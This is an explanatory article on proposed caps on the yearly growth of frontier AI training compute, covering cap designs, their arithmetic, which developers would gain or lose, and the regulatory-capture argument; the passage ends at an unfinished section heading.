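# Who would support and who would oppose a cap on the growth of frontier AI computing power

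## What a cap on compute growth is, and why companies' interests in it are disputed

A cap on compute growth, or growth cap, is a proposed rule that would limit how much the computing power used in the largest AI training runs may grow each year. Its advocates want to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems enough for safety research, law and public institutions to keep up. As of early December 2026, no government has adopted such a rule and no leading AI company has publicly endorsed one. People disagree about which companies would want it. Critics of the industry suspect that the biggest AI companies would welcome a limit that held their competitors back. Others answer that these companies have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers and would fight any limit that constrained them.

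### Training compute and its growth

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers. During training, many thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and adjust these numbers until the model predicts the text well. Further rounds of training teach the model to answer questions, write code and do other tasks. Running the finished model to answer someone's request is called inference.

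Both activities use computation, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, likens that total to the distance a car travels. A chip's rating, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed. The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field. The largest run to date is probably well beyond that, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and companies rarely disclose their totals.

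According to the November 5 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's estimate for AI models since 2010 is a factor of 4.4 a year.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by a factor of only about 1.49 a year since 2023. The product of the two, 5.2, is close to the measured annual growth in compute. A rule that limits training compute therefore mainly limits spending, which is why companies' finances are part of the argument.

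### What a growth cap would permit

A growth cap needs a growth factor, the multiple by which the largest permitted run may increase each year. If the factor is *g* and the limit today is *C*, the limit after *t* years is *g*ᵗ × *C*.

The usual example is a 2023 proposal for all nations, organisations and individuals to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times a year, which allows a doubling every 18 months and a tenfold increase every five years. At the recent pace of 5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The proposal followed the model of the 2°C target in climate diplomacy. It offered one number for people to coordinate around and left enforcement for later.

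Here is how far apart the two rates would drift if both started from Grok 4's estimated total.

| Years elapsed | Limit at 1.6 times a year (FLOP) | Trend at 5 times a year (FLOP) | Trend divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 31 |

The effect of a cap depends as much on its starting level as on its growth factor. The 2023 proposal started at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already exceeded, so it would have blocked runs larger than GPT-4 until about 2029. On the same schedule, the limit for 2026 would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one eightieth of what Grok 4 used, and a run of Grok 4's size would not be legal until 2036. Because a cap that allows steady growth can still act as a long moratorium, whether a company would accept "a cap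 of 1.6 times a year" depends partly on the starting level.

A factor of 1.6 is also close to the rate at which chips become cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost of the largest permitted run would rise by about 6% a year instead of the current 250%, according to a rough calculation from averages. This could relieve the pressure on a company in a spending race or hurt it badly, depending on what it has already bought.

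Three other kinds of rule get confused with a growth cap. A fixed ceiling sets one limit that does not rise on a schedule. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI of general human ability, proposes two such limits in its chapter *How to not build AGI*. They are 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which models run, though governments could adjust both. A growth cap of 1.6 that started from Grok 4 would allow training runs above the first limit within two years. A pause temporarily stops all work on more capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version in which the government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. A ban forbids a kind of system, such as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Under a growth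 cap, by contrast, training continues and the largest runs get bigger every year.

Existing laws set compute thresholds rather than capping growth. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days used 10²⁶, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. A company that crosses a threshold has to meet certain requirements, but may then train a model as large as it can afford. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. The thresholds show that governments are willing to write a FLOP count into law, but they are not a precedent for limiting growth.

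### When a cap binds

A cap binds when it makes companies train with less compute than they otherwise would. A cap that let training compute grow sixfold each year would change little, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown more slowly than that on average. A cap of 1.6 times a year would greatly slow that growth.

A cap on growth can start or stop restricting companies while the law stays the same. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year, half the rate for frontier training compute. The leading companies have been able to increase their training compute faster than the chip supply has grown because they started with a modest share of the world's chips and have been taking a larger one. Epoch AI expects that this may end within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.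 If the largest training runs then grew by only around 2.5 times a year, a cap of 3 times a year would no longer restrict them. A company that foresaw this could support such a cap without sacrificing much, so its support would be little evidence of what it was prepared to give up.

Even a cap that limits compute can leave a good deal of room for progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. If compute growth were capped at 1.6 times a year, effective compute, which counts these algorithmic gains, would still grow roughly 4 times a year, compared with more than 12 times without the cap. Those estimates predate the acceleration of 2026. Don't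 Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who believes that efficiency gains now drive a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. If so, a growth cap would slow progress less than the table above suggests. It would also make good algorithms more valuable relative to large data centers, and some companies are much better placed to benefit from that than others.

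There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. If a cap used the narrower definition, a company at its limit could shift computing power to the later stages.

### Pacing is the wider idea

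Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, by whatever means. A compute cap is only one way to do this, so people can support pacing without supporting a cap. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes input limits, which reduce the resources that go into development; safety gates, which make companies meet a standard before they go further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given time. In this scheme, a cap on compute growth is an input limit rather than a speed limit, because it restricts the computing power used in development, not how much AI systems' abilities improve.

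A growth cap competes with other proposed limits on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the *share* of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement by AI systems that build their successors, by about a year. Unlike a growth cap, this limit would rise with a company's total compute, so a company that doubled its data centers could also double its research compute.

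A person can consistently favor pacing and oppose a growth cap. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. According to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the *capacity* to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but very weak evidence that they support any particular limit on FLOP.

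The companies' own statements also don't propose a cap on compute growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei raised the possibility in September of limiting the compute used for capabilities research, but by the end of November he preferred thresholds based on what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wants to base shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei's September idea is the closest to a growth cap, but it concerned how a company uses its compute and didn't limit how much the largest training run could grow each year.

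### Two accounts of what the companies want

The companies at issue are the leading developers, which train models at or near the largest scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in this group, and Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok, are close to or level with them depending on the month. An entrant is a company that does not yet train at that scale but could try to.

The charge against the leading developers is one of regulatory capture, the steering of rules by regulated companies toward their own benefit. What they would capture is a rent. Economists use the word for profit above what competition would allow, and here the source would be a rule that makes something scarce. (A city that stops issuing taxi licences gives a rent to everyone who already holds one.)

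Applied to a growth cap, the argument is that the leading developers would benefit. They already have the largest models, along with the customers and revenue those models bring in. The surest way for a wealthy entrant to catch up is to pay for a much bigger training run, which is more or less what Musk's company did. Kumar and Manning still listed it among the "relative newcomers" in April 2025, and three months later it released Grok 4, which had the largest known training run. A cap that held each company to 1.6 times its own previous largest run would have made catching up this way impossible. Meanwhile, the leaders could stop outspending each other and keep charging for models that nobody was allowed to surpass by much.

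Critics made versions of this case within days of Amodei's September essay. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" as Amodei uses it "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was asking for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei mentions in the essay that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. These criticisms are about pacing led by the companies. They establish a motive for seeking a growth cap, but none of them shows that a company has sought one. Because nobody has yet drafted such a rule, motive is most of the available evidence.

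The opposing argument is that the leading developers have more to lose from a binding cap than almost anyone, because they have so much money committed to data centers, and that they will stop speaking favorably about pacing once someone proposes a specific number. According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is approaching $1 trillion a year. A data center that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so a company has to commit the money well before it knows what rules will apply when the data center opens. On the current trend, training runs would be 25 times larger after those two years, whereas a growth cap of 1.6 times a year would allow runs only 2.5 times larger. A company that had built for the larger runs would own, or owe rent on, a lot of equipment it could not use as planned. Parekh points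 out that a cap on compute would also directly reduce demand for chips, which would hurt chip suppliers, whereas thresholds based on capability would not directly affect that demand.

How much the companies would lose from a cap depends on what else their chips can do. Chips bought for training can usually run inference, and Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to uses other than training released models, and 70% in 2027 and 2028. If customers want all the inference the companies can sell, the companies would lose far less from a cap on training than the size of their data centers suggests. The argument that a cap would entrench the leaders also has a weakness, because it depends on whose earlier run the growth factor multiplies. A single limit for everyone, based on the industry's largest run, would let entrants catch up with the leaders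 and would stop only the leaders from pulling further ahead.

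## How the design of a cap decides who gains and who loses

A regulator that limits growth to 1.6 times a year would still have to choose whose past training run to multiply by 1.6, which companies to cover, and whether one company can buy another's room to grow. Depending on those choices, the same growth factor can protect the largest company's lead indefinitely or erase it in about two years.

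Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and a close follower's uses 10²⁶, and that both would grow fivefold a year without a cap. An entrant has trained nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP. An open-weight developer trains at the follower's scale but publishes its finished models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one, which is close to the gap between the leader and the follower here, although it compares the countries' total compute rather than individual training runs.

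Without a cap, both training runs grow fivefold a year, so the leader's stays ten times larger. The follower is about 17 months behind, the time it takes for computing power to grow tenfold at that rate. A cap can preserve the tenfold ratio and still lengthen the delay, so it helps to track both.

This table gives the largest runs of the leader and the follower, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years elapsed | No cap (leader / follower) | Own-base cap of 1.6 (leader / follower) | Common ceiling rising 1.6 times a year (leader / follower) |
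|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 |
| 1 | 50 / 5 | 16 / 1.6 | 16 / 5 |
| 2 | 250 / 25 | 25.6 / 2.6 | 25.6 / 25 |
| 3 | 1,250 / 125 | 41 / 4.1 | 41 / 41 |

### A limit measured from each company's own last run

An own-base cap limits each company to training with 1.6 times the compute of its largest previous run. The leader and the follower then grow at the same rate, so the gap between them stays tenfold.

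The gap was already tenfold, but under the cap the follower needs 4.9 years to reach the size of the leader's current run, instead of 17 months. The cap also prevents the follower from catching up in one jump. Without it, the follower could match the leader within a year if it raised enough money to grow fiftyfold.

The entrant does worse, because starting from 10²⁴ it would take almost 15 years to reach 10²⁷, by which time the leader could be at 10³⁰. A company with no previous training run has a base of zero and could not train anything, so any workable rule would need a starting allowance, and the size of that allowance would largely determine what entrants could do. A company could otherwise enter by buying one that already had a large base, which might make a struggling developer's old training run worth more than its products.

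The effect of a cap on the open-weight developer depends largely on how the rule treats models built on other models. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, the 2023 proposal behind the factor of 1.6 (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude), adds the compute of a pretrained model to the total of anything trained from it. Under an own-base cap that did the same, a startup that downloaded a model of 10²⁶ FLOP and adjusted it slightly would be counted as having made a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that run broke the startup's limit, open-weight models would lose many of their users. If it instead became the startup's new base, anyone could match the follower's allowance by downloading and adjusting such a model.

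An own-base cap also rewards developers for expanding quickly before it takes effect. A leader that completes one more fivefold increase before the base date keeps the benefit for as long as the cap lasts. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* raises the related concern that if the limit starts from the level on the day of negotiation, anyone who wants a looser limit gains by stalling. It proposes fixing the base at January 1, 2022, a date that had already passed when the proposal appeared.

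Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research at 15% of a company's compute also favors whoever already has the most chips, although a rich entrant could raise its limit by buying more. Smaller companies would have difficulty using the other 85%. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. An entrant without customers could not do that, nor could an open-weight developer whose users run its models on their own machines. Both would have to rent out their spare chips or leave them idle.

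AI Futures Project argues that a compute-based slowdown would apply to all frontier companies equally, leaving a government little room to punish a company it disliked. This is an advantage over rules that depend on an official's judgment of risk. But a rule that applies equally can still favor some competitors over others. An own-base cap, for example, limits every company to the same growth factor, which keeps them in their existing order.

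### One ceiling for everyone

A common ceiling sets a single limit, which in the example starts at the leader's 10²⁷ FLOP and rises 1.6 times a year. The leader is already at the limit. The follower is far below it and can keep growing fivefold, so each year the gap shrinks by a factor of 5/1.6, or about 3.1. The follower catches up when these reductions multiply to ten:

(5/1.6)ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln(10)/ln(5/1.6) ≈ 2.0 years.

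The cap does not hold the follower back during those two years. The entrant gains too, because after three years it needs 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the largest run instead of 1.25 × 10²⁹, or about one thirtieth as much compute. If its compute grew fivefold a year, the entrant would still need about six years, but one with enough money and chips could get there in a run or two. The open-weight developer reaches the ceiling at the same time as the follower and then gives away models as large as any on sale, which is probably worse for the leader than one more paid competitor.

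The two-year figure depends on how fast the follower can grow. If it grew only 2.5 times a year, roughly the growth rate of the world's AI chip supply, catching up would take about five years. A faster-rising ceiling also helps the leader. If each year the ceiling tripled and the follower grew fivefold, the gap would last four and a half years.

The ceiling's starting level also affects how quickly the leader loses its advantage. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected that a ceiling below GPT-4, which already existed, would make everyone without such a model "2nd-class entities until 2029." In the example, suppose the ceiling started at 10²⁶ and the leader could keep selling the model it had already trained. No company, including the leader, could train another that large for 4.9 years. The leader's advantage would still shrink as the ceiling rose, but more slowly than under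 a ceiling that started at 10²⁷.

If the regulator recalculates the ceiling each year from the largest training run any company has completed, the leader could hold down next year's limit for everybody by training smaller models, because at first only the leader trains at the ceiling. A schedule fixed in advance avoids this.

### Exempting smaller runs

Smaller developers don't need an exemption under a common ceiling, because the limit doesn't affect them. Under an own-base cap, a size threshold could give them room to grow, because only companies above it would be limited to 1.6 times the computing power of their previous training run.

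Whether this helps depends on the threshold. If it is 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower has already reached it, so the gap stays tenfold. If it is 10²⁷, the follower can grow freely for 17 months. By then the leader has reached about 2 × 10²⁷, and the gap stays at a factor of two from then on. Latecomers would remain further behind. An entrant growing fivefold a year from 10²⁴ would reach the higher threshold after 4.3 years, when the leader would be 7.5 times ahead. With the lower threshold, the leader would stay about 38 times ahead.

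A fixed threshold also covers more developers as time passes. Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast a median of 81 by the end of 2028, assuming no cap on growth. They forecast that a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest, would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year (90% interval 6 to 35). The moving threshold is better for entrants, because they can always reach a tenth of the leader's scale before the cap applies to them, although they would get no closer than that.

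Some developers might prefer to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a vetoed California bill. If small models can be that good, an open-weight developer might lose little by remaining exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect large companies to keep models just under any threshold, helped by unsettled questions such as whether failed runs count toward the total.

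They propose instead to decide coverage by company, for instance by its yearly spending on AI research or compute. A growth cap designed this way would cover a very large company however it divided up its training runs, and would exempt a small open-weight developer or a university. It would help a well-funded entrant less, because the entrant's spending would bring it under the cap before it had trained anything large.

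### Allowances that companies can trade

A government could instead cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs and let developers buy and sell permits for shares of it, as Christoph (2026) proposes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

Unlike the other rules, this one limits the industry's total training compute rather than the largest single run. GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute that Kumar and Manning count for models released in 2020, and Minerva used 15% of the 2022 total. Someone who bought every permit could therefore have trained a model with two to seven times the compute of the year's largest without raising the total. A government worried about the biggest runs would need to keep a ceiling on them as well.

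Grandfathering gives out the first permits free, according to past use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the standard emissions-trading formula for a company's free allocation as *A* = *γ* × *H*, where *H* is the company's historical emissions and *γ* is a fraction below one. Replacing *γ* with 1.6 and *H* with the company's largest run last year gives the own-base cap, which is therefore grandfathering without the right to trade.

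In the example, grandfathering next year's total would give the leader permits for 16 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower and the open-weight developer 1.6 × 10²⁶ each, and the entrant almost nothing. If a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP sold for $100 million (also an illustrative figure), the leader's free permits would be worth $1.6 billion and the other two developers' $160 million each. The leader benefits even if it never sells a permit, because it gets for free what a newcomer has to buy. If the government auctioned the same permits instead, it would raise about $1.9 billion, and the leader would have to buy its permits too.

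Whether this changes who trains what, or only who gets rich, is a harder question. Bornstein and Bedi model a company that weighs better performance against a cost *a* per FLOP and a permit price *b*. Its best choice of compute is

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)),

where *k* describes how quickly performance improves with compute. The number of free permits does not appear in the formula. It affects only how many permits the company sells or has to buy. On this model, grandfathering and auctioning lead to the same computation, and the choice between them is purely about money. (The model covers inference, which Bornstein and Bedi would cap instead of training because they consider a blanket cap on development too harsh, but the logic carries over.)

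Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful for frontier training. In the model, each company cares only about its own performance, but a real leader also cares about how its rivals perform. It might refuse to sell permits to a follower, or outbid the follower for permits it doesn't need. The model also lets every company buy whatever is worth buying, but a real entrant has to persuade investors first. Free permits make both problems worse for challengers. An auction would end the leader's free supply but not its motive to keep permits from others, so the rules would probably have to limit how many one company can hold, and might also have to make permits expire. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years, which would make hoarding easy in a training market.

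Bornstein and Bedi rely on the usual argument for giving permits away, that companies might otherwise move abroad. They would avoid plain grandfathering by tying allowances to an efficiency benchmark, and they expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling surplus allowances. However, they measure efficiency in watts per FLOP, which favors the company with the newest chips, and that could easily be the leading company.

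The AI Futures Project supports auctions. In *AI 2040*, its scenario of the policies it recommends, governments auction tradable permits to build compute and robots and share out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend." These payments matter a great deal because only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it. Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objects that the plan "creates state-administered scarcity rents." But any cap that binds creates such rents, and without an auction most of them go to whoever holds the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The public gets the proceeds, but a narrow group still owns the machines, so an auction can take away the leader's windfall without reducing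 its lead.

Christoph would add risk weights, so that a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for each unit of compute. This would probably hurt open-weight developers, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

### What better algorithms change

If algorithms improve at the older estimate of about 2.5 times a year and every company learns the new methods at once, the ratios in the example stay the same, but companies reach any fixed level of ability much sooner. Under the own-base cap, the follower would match the effective compute of the leader's current model in about 20 months instead of 4.9 years. The leader would have a better model by then, so the value of its lead would depend on how many customers paid for the best model rather than one that was good enough.

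CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of ability about a thousandfold in five years, and that developers denied better chips would trail by only two to three years. But it also warned that some leading labs had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models, which could slow the spread of advanced abilities.

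Under a common ceiling, secrecy lets the developer with better methods pull ahead once both have the same raw compute. Suppose the leader's methods improve 2.5 times a year and the follower's only twice. After two years the follower trains with as much raw compute as the leader but is still behind by a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute. From then on the gap widens by 25% a year, because the ceiling stops the follower from making up for weaker methods with bigger runs. If the follower has the better researchers instead, it draws level in about 20 months. Under an own-base cap, it would need ten years to close the gap with the same research advantage.

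The common ceiling also leaves the leader with spare compute for research. In the first year, the leader had planned a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP but may use only 1.6 × 10²⁷. It can put the rest into thousands of smaller experiments, while the follower, still growing at full speed, has no spare compute. Larsen and Dean count such experiments as capabilities research, along with generating data and running models internally to help with either. A cap on the largest training run limits none of these activities. Parrack argues that compute is increasingly used to do research itself, by running AI researchers and parallel experiments. To the extent this is true, the leader may keep more of its lead than the two-year calculation suggests.

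*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would close this gap by counting better algorithms toward the cap. A method that halved the FLOP needed for a given result would double a model's official compute total. With algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year, raw compute would have to fall by 36% a year to stay within a limit of 1.6-fold annual growth. This would take away much of the leader's reward for good research, but only if auditors could see the methods it kept secret.

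Followers can also copy the leader through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives them some of the leader's ability for much less compute. AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies halted, because so much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A cap that slows the leader therefore also slows its imitators to some extent, including open-weight developers that rely on distillation.

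Rules aimed directly at automated research raise the same problem of whether to measure each company against its own past or the industry's. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider requiring companies to use only models that are several months old for AI research. A company that is behind could use the leader's old models if the rule allows any model of that age. If the rule instead limits each company to the ability of its own older models, the company that is behind has to work with weaker AI assistants than the leader.

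### Winners and losers by rule

The table compares each developer's competitive position under a cap with its position without one. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on assumptions beyond the arithmetic.

| Rule | Leader | Close follower | Entrant | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-base cap | Gains: no rival can outspend it | Loses: stays ten times behind | Loses most | Loses* |
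| Common ceiling from the leader's current run | Loses its lead in compute | Gains: level in about two years* | Gains* | Gains* |
| Own-base cap above 10²⁶ FLOP | Gains | Loses: stays ten times behind | Loses* | Loses* |
| Own-base cap above 10²⁷ FLOP | Loses most of its lead | Gains: gap falls to about two | Mixed* | Gains |
| Tradable allowances, grandfathered | Gains permits and their cash value | Mixed: can grow if others sell* | Loses: must buy nearly everything | Mixed* |
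| Tradable allowances, auctioned | Mixed: pays, but may outbid rivals* | Mixed* | Mixed: better than under grandfathering* | Mixed: worse if risk weights apply* |

The entries for the leader and the follower under a plain own-base cap are the most certain, because they hold for any companies that would otherwise grow faster than 1.6 times a year. The gains under a common ceiling occur only if challengers can find the money and chips to keep growing. The result for an entrant facing a threshold depends on whether it can reach the threshold in one jump, before the leader has moved far ahead. The auction entries depend mostly on whether the rules stop the leader from buying permits to keep them from others. The results for open-weight developers are the least certain, because they depend heavily on how a regulator counts reused models and distilled data.

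A leader's secret algorithms could cancel any of the challengers' gains, because challengers might match its compute and still have worse models. A better competitive position also doesn't guarantee a profit, since a leader could keep its place under an own-base cap and still lose money on chips it had bought for larger runs.

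## The argument that leading developers want limits to keep competitors out

An own-base cap would protect the largest developers from their rivals, and many critics suspect that these companies talk about slowing down for that reason. Their suspicion rests on an old idea in economics that established companies often want regulation. The economists who developed this idea in the 1970s and 1980s were more careful about when it holds than most people who now apply it to AI.

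### How a company can profit from a rule that restricts it

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry can ask the state for money, for fixed prices, for help against substitute products or for control over who may enter. It often prefers control of entry to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

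He added that regulators often slow the growth of new companies instead of shutting them out. A new savings and loan company, for instance, could not pay depositors more than the prevailing local rate, so it lacked the simplest way to grow quickly. An own-base cap would restrict a wealthy AI company in much the same way by preventing it from doing a very large training run.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from government, which rarely come up in the AI debate. One is that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's theory into a formal model and found that the costs of using politics limit both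 the number of winners and how much they gain. If Congress wrote a growth cap, it might well give small developers a higher growth factor than OpenAI, which would undo much of the advantage the leaders supposedly want.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains from a rule that also costs it money, which Stigler had not done. Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. A rule that raises the competitors' costs makes them produce less, so the market price rises. The dominant company is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost does.

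For small changes, their model implies that the price rises by

Δ*p* = Δ*MC* × (1 − *s*)*r* / ((1 − *s*)*r* + *d*),

where Δ*MC* is the rise in the competitors' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and *s* is the dominant company's market share. The other two terms measure responses to price: *r* is the percentage by which competitors expand their output when the price rises by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases.

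If the dominant company has 40% of the market, *r* is 2 and *d* is 1, a rule that adds $10 to competitors' cost per unit raises the price by $5.45. The dominant company gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If *d* is 3, meaning customers are more willing to go without, the price rises by only $2.86. A rule can therefore raise every company's costs and still benefit the dominant company, but it has to raise competitors' costs considerably more.

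Salop and Scheffman thought this strategy more credible than a price war because the dominant company needn't lose money first, its competitors needn't leave the market, and the change is often hard to reverse. They also showed that a cost increase that falls equally on every company can raise the whole industry's profits, if barriers keep newcomers out and customers keep buying. In that case the established companies all gain, as in a cartel, without excluding one another.

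A growth cap prevents companies from training a larger model at any price, rather than raising the cost of each answer a model gives. The leader would therefore profit from a cap only if it gained more from its rivals' weaker models, through higher prices or extra customers, than it lost by selling a weaker model itself and owning chips it couldn't use as planned. An own-base cap could meet this condition, because it holds the follower far behind for years. A common ceiling set at the leader's current scale almost certainly would not, because at first it restricts only the leader. A wish to exclude rivals can therefore explain why a company would support an own-base cap, but not why it would support a common ceiling.

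*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why such rules find support outside the industry. The title refers to bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. According to a later summary by the Cato Institute, churchgoers supported the bans on moral grounds and bootleggers supported them because they limited competition. Yandle found similar alliances in environmental policy and interstate trucking. The moral supporters in such alliances give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups never need to meet.

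When this comparison is applied to AI, people worried about catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The roles are harder to separate than they were with alcohol, because the same company can have founders who fear AI and make its money by selling it.

### The accusation and the people who make it

Venture investors applied the argument to AI in 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for regulation. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reports that Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz warned in June of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors." In September, Bill Gurley of Benchmark quoted Stigler at a conference and said that the established AI companies were spreading a negative message about open-source models because they knew those models were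 their biggest threat.

David Sacks has made this accusation the longest. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president on science and technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he conceded that the motive might be ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors.

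After Amodei's essay on pacing in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but to stop pretending they needed antitrust relief "so you can form a cartel." The Next Web's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability. Some on the left share this suspicion. In The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah attacked Trump for rejecting regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

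The fullest statement comes from Erickson (2026), in *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a newspaper-style column that, by Erickson's own account, Anthropic's model Claude wrote with only a few edits from him. It is more useful for its reasoning than for its facts. The reasoning runs as follows:

- Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field but lack the profits of a company like Meta, whose open models trail theirs by only a few months.
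- Audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot.
- A federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop startups.
- The agency would rely on experts and evaluators with ties to Anthropic's investors.
- Amodei therefore asks for audits and says nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic money.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more generally that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, and that the resulting safeguards "double as moats."

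Most of these accusers have a stake in the outcome. Mollman notes that venture capitalists benefit when the startups they own can challenge the leaders. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir backed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, according to Quartz (2026). Nvidia sells chips for training and running such models, and Meta has published its own. These interests don't refute the accusation, but they do mean that some accusers would be better off if almost any rule failed, including one that hurt only the leaders.

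### How much entry is left to prevent

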